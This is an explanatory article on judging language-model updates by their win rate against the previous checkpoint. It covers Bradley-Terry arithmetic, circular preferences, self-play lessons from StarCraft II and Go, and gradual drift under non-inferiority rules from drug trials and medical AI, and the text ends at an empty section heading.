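# Measuring a Model's Alignment Against Its Own Previous Checkpoint: What the Comparison Shows and What It Misses

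## Comparing a model with its own previous version

Developers often evaluate a new version of a language model by comparing it with the version it would replace. They give both versions the same prompts, have a person or another language model judge which answer to each prompt is better, and report how often the new version won. Companies quote such figures at release. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), which announces a chatbot model, reports that the new model was preferred to its predecessor 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, an announcement from February 2026, reports that early users in a coding tool preferred the new model to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time.

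Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its makers and users intend. Much of what people want from a model, such as tact, candour and sensible refusals, has no answer key, but a judge can still choose between an answer from the current model and one from its previous version. These choices are a proxy for alignment, and it is not obvious what a long run of choices favouring the newer version establishes about it.

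### Checkpoints and iterations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad stages of training a language model. In pre-training, developers feed the model massive amounts of varied data to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by supervised fine-tuning (further training on a specific dataset) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. If the rewards reflect human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

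A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training or release history. Post-training builds each checkpoint from the previous one, so effects carry over. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses five different sequences of training stages, because a single sequence could not separate the effect of the latest stage from the effects of earlier ones. Inherited effects matter for any comparison between consecutive checkpoints. If an early stage leaves a model too ready to agree with its users, the next checkpoint may well start with the same fault, and a judge who sees it in both answers has no reason to mark either one down for it.

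An iteration is one round of training in which the current version of a model helps produce the data or feedback for the next. The current version may write answers that people then rate, or it may grade its own answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a deployed commercial chatbot whose developers add a new batch of preference data at each iteration and retrain the model that predicts people's preferences.

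The previous version is the checkpoint immediately before the one under test, so it changes with every update. Once version 4 has replaced version 3, version 5 has to beat version 4. The two checkpoints can be months apart, as with public releases, or separated by a small fraction of a training run.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a team sends 500 prompts to both versions under the same settings and removes the version names from the answers. The judge reads each prompt with its two answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie.

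The team then swaps the answers and asks the judge again, because judges often favour a position on the page. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter language model judged pairs of continuations of web text and preferred the first one 58.1% of the time. Its verdicts in the two orders agreed on 77.3% of matches. The researchers counted a win only when the judge chose the same model in both orders, and they recorded the rest as ties. The judge itself declared a tie in only 0.3% of its calls, so nearly every tie in the results came from a verdict that changed when the answers were swapped. Such a tie mainly shows that the judge could not reliably separate the two answers, and it is weak evidence that they are equally good.

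Other researchers average the results from the two orders. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) averages the probability that the judge assigned to each answer over both orders. *Before the Action* (2026) had the judge choose among five verdicts, from significantly better to significantly worse, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and averaged the two results. Averaging and the agreement rule can give different scores. If the new version wins clearly in one order and loses slightly in the other, the agreement rule gives a tie, worth 0.5, while averaging gives (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.625.

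After that the team counts. The usual formula, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out for a tuned model against its own base model, is:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / prompts

Applied to a new version and the one before it, this is the self-relative win rate. A value of 50% means that the judge had no overall preference. Since wins, ties and losses together make up all the prompts, the same formula can take another form:

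win rate = ½ + (wins − losses) / (2 × prompts)

The second form makes plain that the rate depends only on the margin between wins and losses. Very different updates can therefore share a rate, as in these three invented results on 100 prompts:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Wins / (wins + losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Update B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 67% |
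| Update C | 20 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

The judge rated the answer worse after Update A on 40 prompts and after Update C on none. Readers can't tell the two updates apart if the developer publishes only "60%".

The last column uses a different convention, which leaves out ties. *GAMEGO* (2026) uses it for checkpoints of a model that writes video games. Six hired experts played the games in pairs, and a checkpoint from the second pass through the training data scored 0.852 against the base model. That figure cannot be compared directly with a win rate that counts ties as half, because removing ties moves a result further from 50%.

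The measured rate is also subject to sampling error. With 500 prompts and no ties, a rate of 60% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus four percentage points. With update C's proportions, the margin is less than two points because most of the verdicts are identical.

### Strengths, odds and the adding of gains

A win rate describes one pair of models. To connect several pairs, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), it is also the basis of the Elo ratings of chess players. The model gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

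P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Dividing the probability that A wins by the probability that B wins gives the odds, e^(a − b). The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is a − b, the difference in strengths. These differences add, so the gap between version 1 and version 4 is the sum of the gaps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4.

If each of three updates has a 60% win rate over the version before it, the odds at each step are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, these odds multiply, so the odds for version 4 against version 1 are 1.5³, or 3.375 to 1. A judge who compares the two directly should then prefer version 4 on about 77% of prompts (3.375 / 4.375). On the Elo scale, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) defines it, each step is worth about 70 points and the three together about 211.

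The same arithmetic can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has reported. Anthropic reports that users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 70% of the time, and to Opus 4.5, a larger model, 59% of the time. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.364, and their difference, 0.483, implies that users would prefer Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 about 62% of the time. This assumes that the two published figures came from similar users and tasks.

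Only differences in strength are meaningful. Adding 100 to every model's strength changes no prediction, so even a long chain of win rates can't show how good a model is in absolute terms. Strength also depends on the set of prompts and the judge. If the judge prefers long answers, long-winded models get higher strengths.

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so evaluators commonly count a tie as half a win. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) points out that rating systems then treat the tie as a sign of equality and pull the two ratings together. If ties were left out, update C in the table would have infinite log-odds. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports poor Bradley-Terry rankings where a large fraction of comparisons were draws, but in a simulation with generated text, the rankings had a correlation of 0.8 with the reference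 order even when half the outcomes were ties.

A bigger assumption is that one score per model is enough to predict how any two models compare. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. If gains add, the 50% result means GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o have equal scores, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The discrepancy is small, but it makes the assumption that gains add a hypothesis that needs checking against a direct comparison.

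### Three possible references

A developer can measure a new version of a model against the previous version, a fixed baseline, or an absolute benchmark. A fixed baseline is a reference model that stays the same across versions. It may be an outside model or a frozen early version of the developer's own. An absolute benchmark scores one model's answers against a standard, such as correctness or the refusal of harmful requests, without using a second model.

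| Reference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Previous version | Does the judge prefer the new version to the one in use? |
| Fixed baseline | How does the new version stand against a point that does not move? |
| Absolute benchmark | How often does the new version meet a stated standard? |

In the widely used test AlpacaEval, a judge compares every model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. One advantage of a fixed baseline is that it requires fewer comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used 22 models and 750 prompts. Comparing the models with one baseline took 16,500 comparisons per judge, whereas comparing every model with every other took 173,250.

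Developers also apply absolute measures to an old and a new version side by side. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the updated model than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Each answer is judged by an absolute standard, whether it contains an error, but the 68% figure is relative and doesn't show how often either model makes errors. A fall from 50 faulty answers in a hundred to 16 and a fall from 5 to 1.6 are both reductions of 68%.

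A model can be measured against several references at once. xAI published the preference for its new model over the previous Grok, along with the new model's rating on a public leaderboard, where the opponents are a changing pool of outside models, and measurements of how often it made false claims. Such results can differ without any of them being wrong. A new version may win 60% of comparisons with its predecessor while both fail a safety benchmark.

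### Why teams use the previous version

A team about to release an update usually chooses between shipping the new version and keeping the old one. Comparing the two informs that choice, and the team can use whatever prompts it cares about. For two weeks in November 2025, xAI routed a growing share of traffic to early builds of its new model and ran blind comparisons on its own customers' prompts. It would have learned less about whether its users were better off from a score against an outside model.

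The comparison can also detect a change with fewer prompts, because both versions answer the same ones. *TestPrism* (2026) illustrates this benefit, though it compared two strategies for one model rather than two model versions. It ran an initial and a revised strategy on the same 100 tasks. Both succeeded on 46 tasks and both failed on 40; the revised strategy gained 12 tasks and lost 2. The 86 tasks with equal outcomes do not favour either strategy, so the paper's exact McNemar test used only the other 14. If each of those 14 had been equally likely to favour either strategy, the probability of at least 12 favouring the revised one would have been 0.0065. With a separate sample of 100 tasks for each strategy, the same totals of 48 and 58 successes would have given a probability of about 0.08, and chance would have been a plausible explanation for the improvement.

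The method also doesn't require a correct answer to compare with. That matters for advice, creative writing and forming hypotheses, where many different answers can be good and matching a reference answer is a poor test. When a judge scores each answer separately instead, the scores bunch together. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100, about 67% of pairs received identical scores. When the same judge compared the two answers directly, it almost always picked one as better. The paper also cautions, citing other work, that direct comparison can amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt.

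Finally, the self-relative win rate does not saturate. A benchmark can show almost no further improvement once two versions both score 99% on it, but the win rate restarts from 50% at each update because the reference improves along with the models.

Critics suspect the method has three weaknesses. Judges may give too much weight to an answer's length and style, so a version can win without being better. An average preference may hide specific losses, such as new failures on a few medical questions when hundreds of other answers improved. And because each version is compared with the one before it, losses too small to block any single release may add up over many.

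## What a series of wins over the previous version implies

Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model, and each wins 60% of its comparisons with the version before it. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a judge should prefer the tenth version to the first on about 97% of prompts. But nobody has compared those two versions directly. Even with these nine win rates, the tenth version might lose to the first, win but do more serious harm, or still be poor in absolute terms.

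### The same win rate for good and bad models

Suppose a judge compares a model with its previous version on 100 medical questions, preferring a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise declaring a tie. Wins minus losses then equals the increase in correct answers. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that goes from 90 correct answers to 95 has a win rate of 52.5%, and so does a model that goes from 5 to 10. The second model still gets 90 questions wrong, so nobody should rely on it for medical advice.

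### Wins that run in a circle

Wins also need not add up to progress. Imagine a judge who looks at three qualities and prefers whichever answer is better on two of them. Three successive versions have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Version 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Version 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Version 1 beats version 0 on warmth and brevity, and version 2 beats version 1 on accuracy and brevity. The developer has recorded two wins in a row, yet version 0 beats version 2 on accuracy and warmth. Releasing version 0 again as version 3 would therefore count as a third win.

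A model can even win three comparisons in a row and end up worse on all three qualities than when it started. A version 3 with scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 would beat version 2 on accuracy and warmth, but it would be worse than version 0 on all three.

The judge in this example ranks the versions consistently on each quality, and the circle comes from counting. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) points out that "longer than" is a transitive relation between sticks, while "longer more often than" can be circular. A win rate is also a "more often than" relation, because it counts the prompts on which one version's answer is better. If the three qualities are replaced with three equally large groups of prompts, say coding, medicine and letter-writing, each version wins 67% of comparisons with its predecessor and version 0 wins 67% against version 2, even though the judge's rankings are consistent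 on every prompt.

Comparisons between neighbouring versions cannot reveal such a circle. Ten versions form 45 pairs, and a chain of updates covers only nine of them. If none of those nine win rates is 0% or 100%, an analyst can reproduce them all exactly by giving the first version any strength and adding the log-odds of each win rate to get the next version's strength. The Bradley-Terry model therefore fits every such chain perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the gains add up. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a player who seems dominated may belong to a circle that nobody has fully observed. Testing for one requires directly comparing versions that are further apart.

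Adding the log-odds of successive updates can give badly wrong predictions even when the versions don't beat each other in a circle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a family of cases like the following. Version 1 beats version 0 on 95% of prompts, and version 2 beats each of the others on 55%. The order is consistent, with version 2 first, version 1 second and version 0 last. But adding the log-odds of the two updates predicts that version 2 will beat version 0 on about 96% of prompts, and it actually does so on only 55%. An Elo rating fitted to all three results would put version 1 first, because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and version 2 wins only 55%.

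### Counting wins ignores how much is at stake

Suppose a new version is slightly better than the old one on 600 of 1,000 prompts, slightly worse on 390, and seriously harmful on the remaining 10, where it might recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. The old version was seriously harmful on 2 of the 1,000. The new version's win rate is 60%, but it gives seriously harmful answers five times as often.

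Whether this update is an improvement depends on how bad a serious harm is. If the old version's 2 harmful answers fell among the same 10 prompts, the update brings 210 more slight gains than slight losses, and 8 more serious harms. The model is then worse overall if one serious harm outweighs about 26 slight gains. Most people would weigh a dangerous dose far more heavily than that, but the win rate counts every win and loss equally.

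Graded verdicts help a little in measuring the size of an improvement, but on the five-step scale in *Before the Action*, the penalty for a dangerous answer is only twice as large as the penalty for a slightly clumsy one. Asking more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements have win rates near 100%.

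Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method that uses only the order of people's preferences can always pick the best model. In their example, one model wins on two prompts out of three, by 0.2 units of value each time, while the other avoids a critical medical error worth 100 units. Someone who cared mainly about polish and someone who cared mainly about safety would give the same three verdicts but want different models. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often choosing by win rate selects the wrong model in practice.

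The researchers also collected evidence that the size of an improvement varies widely. They asked five people how much they would pay for the better of two answers, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the better answer explained common data structures and the other was an error code, and the value of the improvement was 6.34. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately but one was more formal and informative, and the value was 0.13. A win rate would count each of these as one win. The raters said that stating a value took only 6 to 10% longer than choosing an answer, though the sums were hypothetical.

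### When wins do establish progress

If each version beats the one before it, the newest version is better than the oldest, provided that the judge applies one stable, transitive standard that covers what matters. Write f for the score that this standard gives a version. If version 1 beats version 0 and version 2 beats version 1, then f(1) > f(0) and f(2) > f(1), so f(2) > f(0). The same reasoning extends to any number of updates, so there is no need to test the newest version against the oldest.

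The medical test above comes close to this ideal. As long as the questions stay the same and the judge can recognise a correct answer, each margin equals the change in the number of correct answers, and these changes add up exactly to the total change. Open-ended conversation is further from the ideal. If a developer replaces the judge between releases, the first judge may favour a warmer model and the second a terser one, so the second change may undo the first. If the judge stays the same but overlooks dangerous advice, a series of wins can show steady progress in other qualities but not in safety.

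Because of sampling error, a version that scores 51% against its predecessor may actually be slightly worse, and such losses can accumulate over many releases. Even a consistent order among versions doesn't show how large the total improvement is, as the case from Bertrand and colleagues illustrates.

### Separating strength from circles

The best-developed theory of this problem comes from games, because programs that learn games often train against their own earlier versions. It assigns each pair of players a margin, such as one player's win rate minus 50%. In a purely transitive game, each player has a strength, and the margin is the difference between the two players' strengths. In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each player's margins against all the others add up to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's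 loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies this split to the preferences that developers use to align language models. It defines a player's strength as its average margin against the whole field. The transitive part of two players' result is the difference between their strengths, and the rest is cyclic.

Here is an invented case with three versions. Version 1 beats version 0 with 60%, version 2 beats version 1 with 60%, and version 0 beats version 2 with 54%. Averaging each version's margins, and counting a margin of zero against itself, gives strengths of −2, 0 and +2 percentage points. The results then divide as follows:

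| Comparison | Margin over 50% | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 against version 0 | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| Version 2 against version 1 | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| Version 2 against version 0 | −4 | +4 | −8 |

The developer sees two improvements of ten points, but only two points of each reflect greater strength, and that strength is relative to this field of three.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that how often strategies beat one another in circles depends on skill. The top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents the variety of strategies that form such circles. The top is widest at middling skill, where many styles of play are about equally good and each has its counters. It narrows towards the best players, because fewer styles are competitive at that level, and towards the bottom, because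 few strategies lose to everyone.

They found this shape in all nine real games they examined, typically using about 1,000 computer players per game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in chess games between humans. Bertrand and colleagues analysed more than 4.7 million games of chess and 1.7 million of the video game StarCraft II, and chess looked more transitive.

Czarnecki and colleagues also ran a learning experiment in which they kept a pool of players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the pool on average. With a pool of one, this amounts to requiring that each version beat the last. Small pools cycled through strategies in all of the real games, while pools above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

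### Why StarCraft training kept old opponents

A program that beats its previous version can still lose to earlier ones. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, relies on the assumption that this won't happen. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about the company's StarCraft II program, illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then by one that plays scissors, and then by one that plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it. StarCraft II has the same structure on a larger scale because players build armies from units that counter one another.

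Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the remedy, which they call a league, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main players trained against themselves and against past players of every kind, with extra games against those they tended to lose to. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the current main players or in the league as a whole. The league grew to almost 900 players over 44 days, and the resulting program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

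In a smaller experiment, the team compared training methods by their Elo rating against a set of test opponents and by their lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training. Plain self-play earned a high rating but did worse against some of its own past versions, which the rating alone would not have revealed. Circles are avoidable, since recent players in the full league largely dominated the older ones.

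### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go should be a more favourable case, because top programs play far above human level, where the spinning-top picture predicts few circles. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that in KataGo's original training, a new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games between them. This rule directly compares each new network with the previous version, though later KataGo networks may have followed other rules.

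In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent only to beat a fixed, later KataGo network. This took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches ahead. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

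The opponent beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the opponent loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, often while KataGo still estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%. A Go expert on the research team learned the tactic from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

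KataGo also seems to have lost some weaknesses and acquired others as its overall strength rose during training. An attack that worked on the latest network also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a still earlier one. An attack on that earliest checkpoint did poorly against the two later networks.

KataGo's developer and two research teams have tried to fix the fault. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests several defences, including a network with a different architecture, the vision transformer. The table lists how often attackers won, with KataGo's or the new program's visits per move in brackets where they matter.

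| Repair | Known attack | New or retrained attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending the game early by passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% (4,096) | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) | Wang and colleagues |
| More practice of the same kind, network of May 2024 | 0% | 56% (65,536) | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Low single-digit percentage | 81% (512) | Tseng and colleagues |
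| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | Tseng and colleagues |

The nine alternating rounds are the closest parallel to a series of releases. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved program. By the end, the program could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker using less than 5% of the program's computing power still won 81% of games. The repair helped somewhat, since that attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the program made 4,096 visits per move. But the attacker from the last round won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

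In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the older architecture with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe the resulting network as more robust but still vulnerable. Since changing the architecture did not remove the fault, they suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. They did not test this explanation directly.

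The pattern also appears outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of programs for a card game, found that closely matched programs were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. That result comes from a single training run for each defence.

### Where the analogy with language models is weak

A Go opponent can steer the game towards a position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly, whereas two language models answering the same prompt don't affect each other's answers. For a language model, the equivalent of a hostile opponent is a user who searches for prompts that produce bad answers. A test set of only ordinary prompts would miss those failures whichever model was used for comparison, so the Go result partly reflects the risk of narrow test conditions rather than a problem with using the previous version as a reference.

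Language models also learn from a great deal of human writing and feedback, which plain self-play lacks. Many of their qualities can improve together. A larger, better-trained model may be more accurate and write more clearly, which makes consistent rankings more likely. There is little direct evidence of circular preferences between whole models. Xu and colleagues found them on some individual prompts, but found none among 20 whole models once they balanced the order of the answers. However, those 20 were mostly quite different models, not successive versions of one.

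It is easier to determine the winner in a game than in a comparison of language models. Go has fixed rules that decide who won, so KataGo's victories over its earlier networks were real victories at Go. With language models, a judge decides, and a new version can win by writing longer answers.

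## How small permitted losses add up over many updates

A team may release a new version that is cheaper or faster to run even if its answers are slightly worse than the previous version's. Suppose the rule is a win rate of at least 48% against the previous version, and each of twenty successive releases scores exactly 48%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the newest version would win only about 17% of comparisons with the first. No single release would have looked alarming, and with 500 prompts, sampling error would make it hard to tell 48% from 50%.

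The largest loss that such a rule allows is called its non-inferiority margin. The term comes from drug trials, as does "bio-creep", the name for the gradual deterioration that can follow. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which researchers test the next one.

### Drugs that need only be "not much worse"

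Researchers usually show that a drug works by comparing it with a placebo. When a serious illness already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. If the new drug has other advantages, such as fewer side effects or a lower price, they only have to rule out that it is less effective by more than a set margin.

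Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, considers a standard antibiotic that cures 80% of patients. In a trial with 300 patients and a margin of 15 percentage points, a new antibiotic can pass even if its observed cure rate is 5.9 points lower. A drug whose true cure rate is 10 points lower, which leaves 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%, has an 18% chance of passing. If doctors adopt that drug as the new standard, the next one only has to be not much worse than it. Fleming warns that two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market.

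A trial of antifungal drugs shows how much depends on the margin. Voriconazole succeeded in 23.7% of patients and the existing treatment in 30.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 percentage points worse to 0.1 points worse for voriconazole. The interval excludes zero, so voriconazole did worse by the usual statistical standard, but it would still have passed with a margin of 15 points. In 2001 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the evidence of its efficacy inadequate. If the FDA had accepted the 15-point margin, an even weaker drug could have qualified by comparison with voriconazole.

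Narrower margins require larger trials, which cost more. In Fleming's antibiotic example, a trial with a 10-point margin needs 672 patients if the two drugs are equally good, but only 374 if the new one is 3 points better. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, suggests that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and expense of huge trials.

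Sloppy trials also make a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because they tend to hide differences. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. An unreliable judge of language models could have a similar effect. If the team records the judge's inconsistent verdicts as ties, the win rate moves towards 50%, which makes it easier to show that a new version is "not much worse", though harder to show that it is better.

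It is harder to establish how often bio-creep has happened. Fleming notes that the FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics each for ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis after generations of non-inferiority trials. He argues that these drugs may not benefit patients, but he doesn't measure a decline from one generation to the next. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drug trials, still treats the risk as real and recommends basing the margin partly on the reference drug's original placebo trials. The standard for each new drug then depends partly on evidence from outside the chain of comparisons.

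### Twenty acceptable updates that make a model worse

Companies can change software much faster than they can change a drug. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical AI update their products under a plan agreed in advance, but it did not specify what test an update should pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compared several possible rules.

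They began by defining an acceptable update. Call the margin e. A new version is acceptable relative to an old one if no measure of its performance falls by more than e and at least one measure rises. In symbols, with m(k) for the score on measure k:

m(k, new) ≥ m(k, old) − e for every k, and m(k, new) > m(k, old) for at least one k

The simulations used two measures of a diagnostic test: sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. The margin lets a developer accept a small loss in one in exchange for a gain in the other. Without it, even a large gain in sensitivity could not justify a tiny loss of specificity.

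But the margin also means that acceptable steps don't add up to an acceptable whole. Suppose each update loses e/2 on one measure and gains e/4 on the other, and the two measures take turns. These are the step sizes that Feng and colleagues used. With both measures starting at 80% and a margin of 5 points, the results are:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable against previous version? | Acceptable against original? |
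|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | | |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% | Yes | No |

Every pair of updates lowers both measures by e/4, or 1.25 points. After 20 updates, both are down by 2.5e, or 12.5 points, although no single update lowered either measure by more than 2.5 points. Version 2 would already fail a comparison with the original, because it is lower on both measures.

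The judge in this example makes no mistakes and there is no sampling error, so the deterioration comes entirely from moving the reference after each update. A language model could deteriorate in the same way if its developer allowed, for example, a small loss of accuracy in one release and a small loss of sensible refusals in the next.

### Four rules for approving updates

Feng and colleagues compared four main rules for approving updates. "Reset" tests each update against the latest approved version, and "Baseline" tests it against the original. Both allow a 5% chance of error in each test. The other two test each update against all previously approved versions and also limit errors over time.

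The first of these stricter rules, called BAC for "bad approval count", counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved before it. The rule keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window below a set limit. The simulations used a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds. To stay below the limit, the rule gives the developer an error budget. Each new proposal uses part of the budget, and the developer gets that part back once the proposal leaves the window. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, a budget of 0.2 allows each an error rate of about 1.3%, so an update needs stronger evidence than under Reset.

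The other strict rule, BABR, also rewards real progress. A version becomes a "benchmark" if it proves superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses, and each new benchmark earns the developer more budget. BABR does not reward approvals themselves because a developer could collect those without improving anything. For example, if one version has 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity and another has 78% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a margin of 5 points makes each an acceptable update to the other, so a developer could alternate between them forever.

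The team ran each simulation 50 times. One simulation lasted 200 rounds, and every proposed update followed the pattern in the table above. Another lasted 100 rounds, and its proposals improved for the first 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The approval counts below are averages and exclude the initial model. Final specificity was almost the same as final sensitivity in every case.

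| Rule | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Mixed updates: updates approved | Mixed updates: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

Under Reset, steady decline lowered both measures by about seven points. The loss would have been larger if the statistical tests had not stopped most of the updates. Under Baseline and the two strict rules, the loss was only about a point.

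With mixed updates, the ranking changed. Reset did best, and Baseline did little better than approving every update, which ended at 71.1%. Once the models had improved well beyond the original, matching the original was too easy a test, and Baseline approved versions much worse than the one in use. In its worst 15-round window, Baseline made 6.3 bad approvals on average, compared with 0.02 for Reset.

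An update is acceptable if no measure falls more than e below its level in the version used for comparison. Even if the tests are accurate, comparing each update only with the latest version allows a new loss of up to e every time, so the rule doesn't limit the total loss. Comparing each update with the original prevents any measure from falling more than e below its starting point, but allows later gains to be lost. Comparing it with every approved version prevents any measure from falling more than e below the best level that any of them reached.

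### What strict rules cost

Strict rules also block improvements. Feng and colleagues don't report what share of good updates each rule refused, but two of their simulations show how much this caution reduced performance. In one, a developer retrained a simple model as more data arrived over 40 rounds. Approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2% over the run, compared with 84.0% for Reset and 82.5% for the two strict rules. They all ended at about 95 to 96%, because the developer eventually proposed an improvement large enough for any of the tests to detect. Without updates, sensitivity would have stayed at 57.4%.

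The other simulation was meant to be harder on the strict rules. The developer aimed each proposal 4% above the version in use, so waiting did not produce a larger and more easily detected gain. Over 20 rounds, Reset approved 3.4 updates on average, and BAC and BABR about 3 each. Average sensitivity was 77.1% under Reset, 75.7% under BABR and 75.3% under BAC. The study lists final sensitivity as about 80% for all three in its table, but mentions a 4% gap between the final models under Reset and BABR in its text. Going by the table, the strict rules mostly delayed the improvements, and patients tested during the delay would get a less sensitive test.

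An old reference can also become irrelevant. Fleming gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic that was once highly effective. If resistant bacteria have since spread, a new drug can match vancomycin because neither works. A frozen language model may likewise become a poor reference if users start asking for things it could never do, since almost any newer version would beat it.

Keeping more references doesn't solve this problem. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues made the models' accuracy rise and fall over time, so updates that were worse on average sometimes looked better. BAC still controlled its errors when the models' accuracy rose and fell together, but when it didn't, BAC approved bad updates and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for leaving the original in place.

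The researchers conclude that their strict rules can't control errors indefinitely without sacrificing much of the improvement. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

### Limits on how far training may move a model

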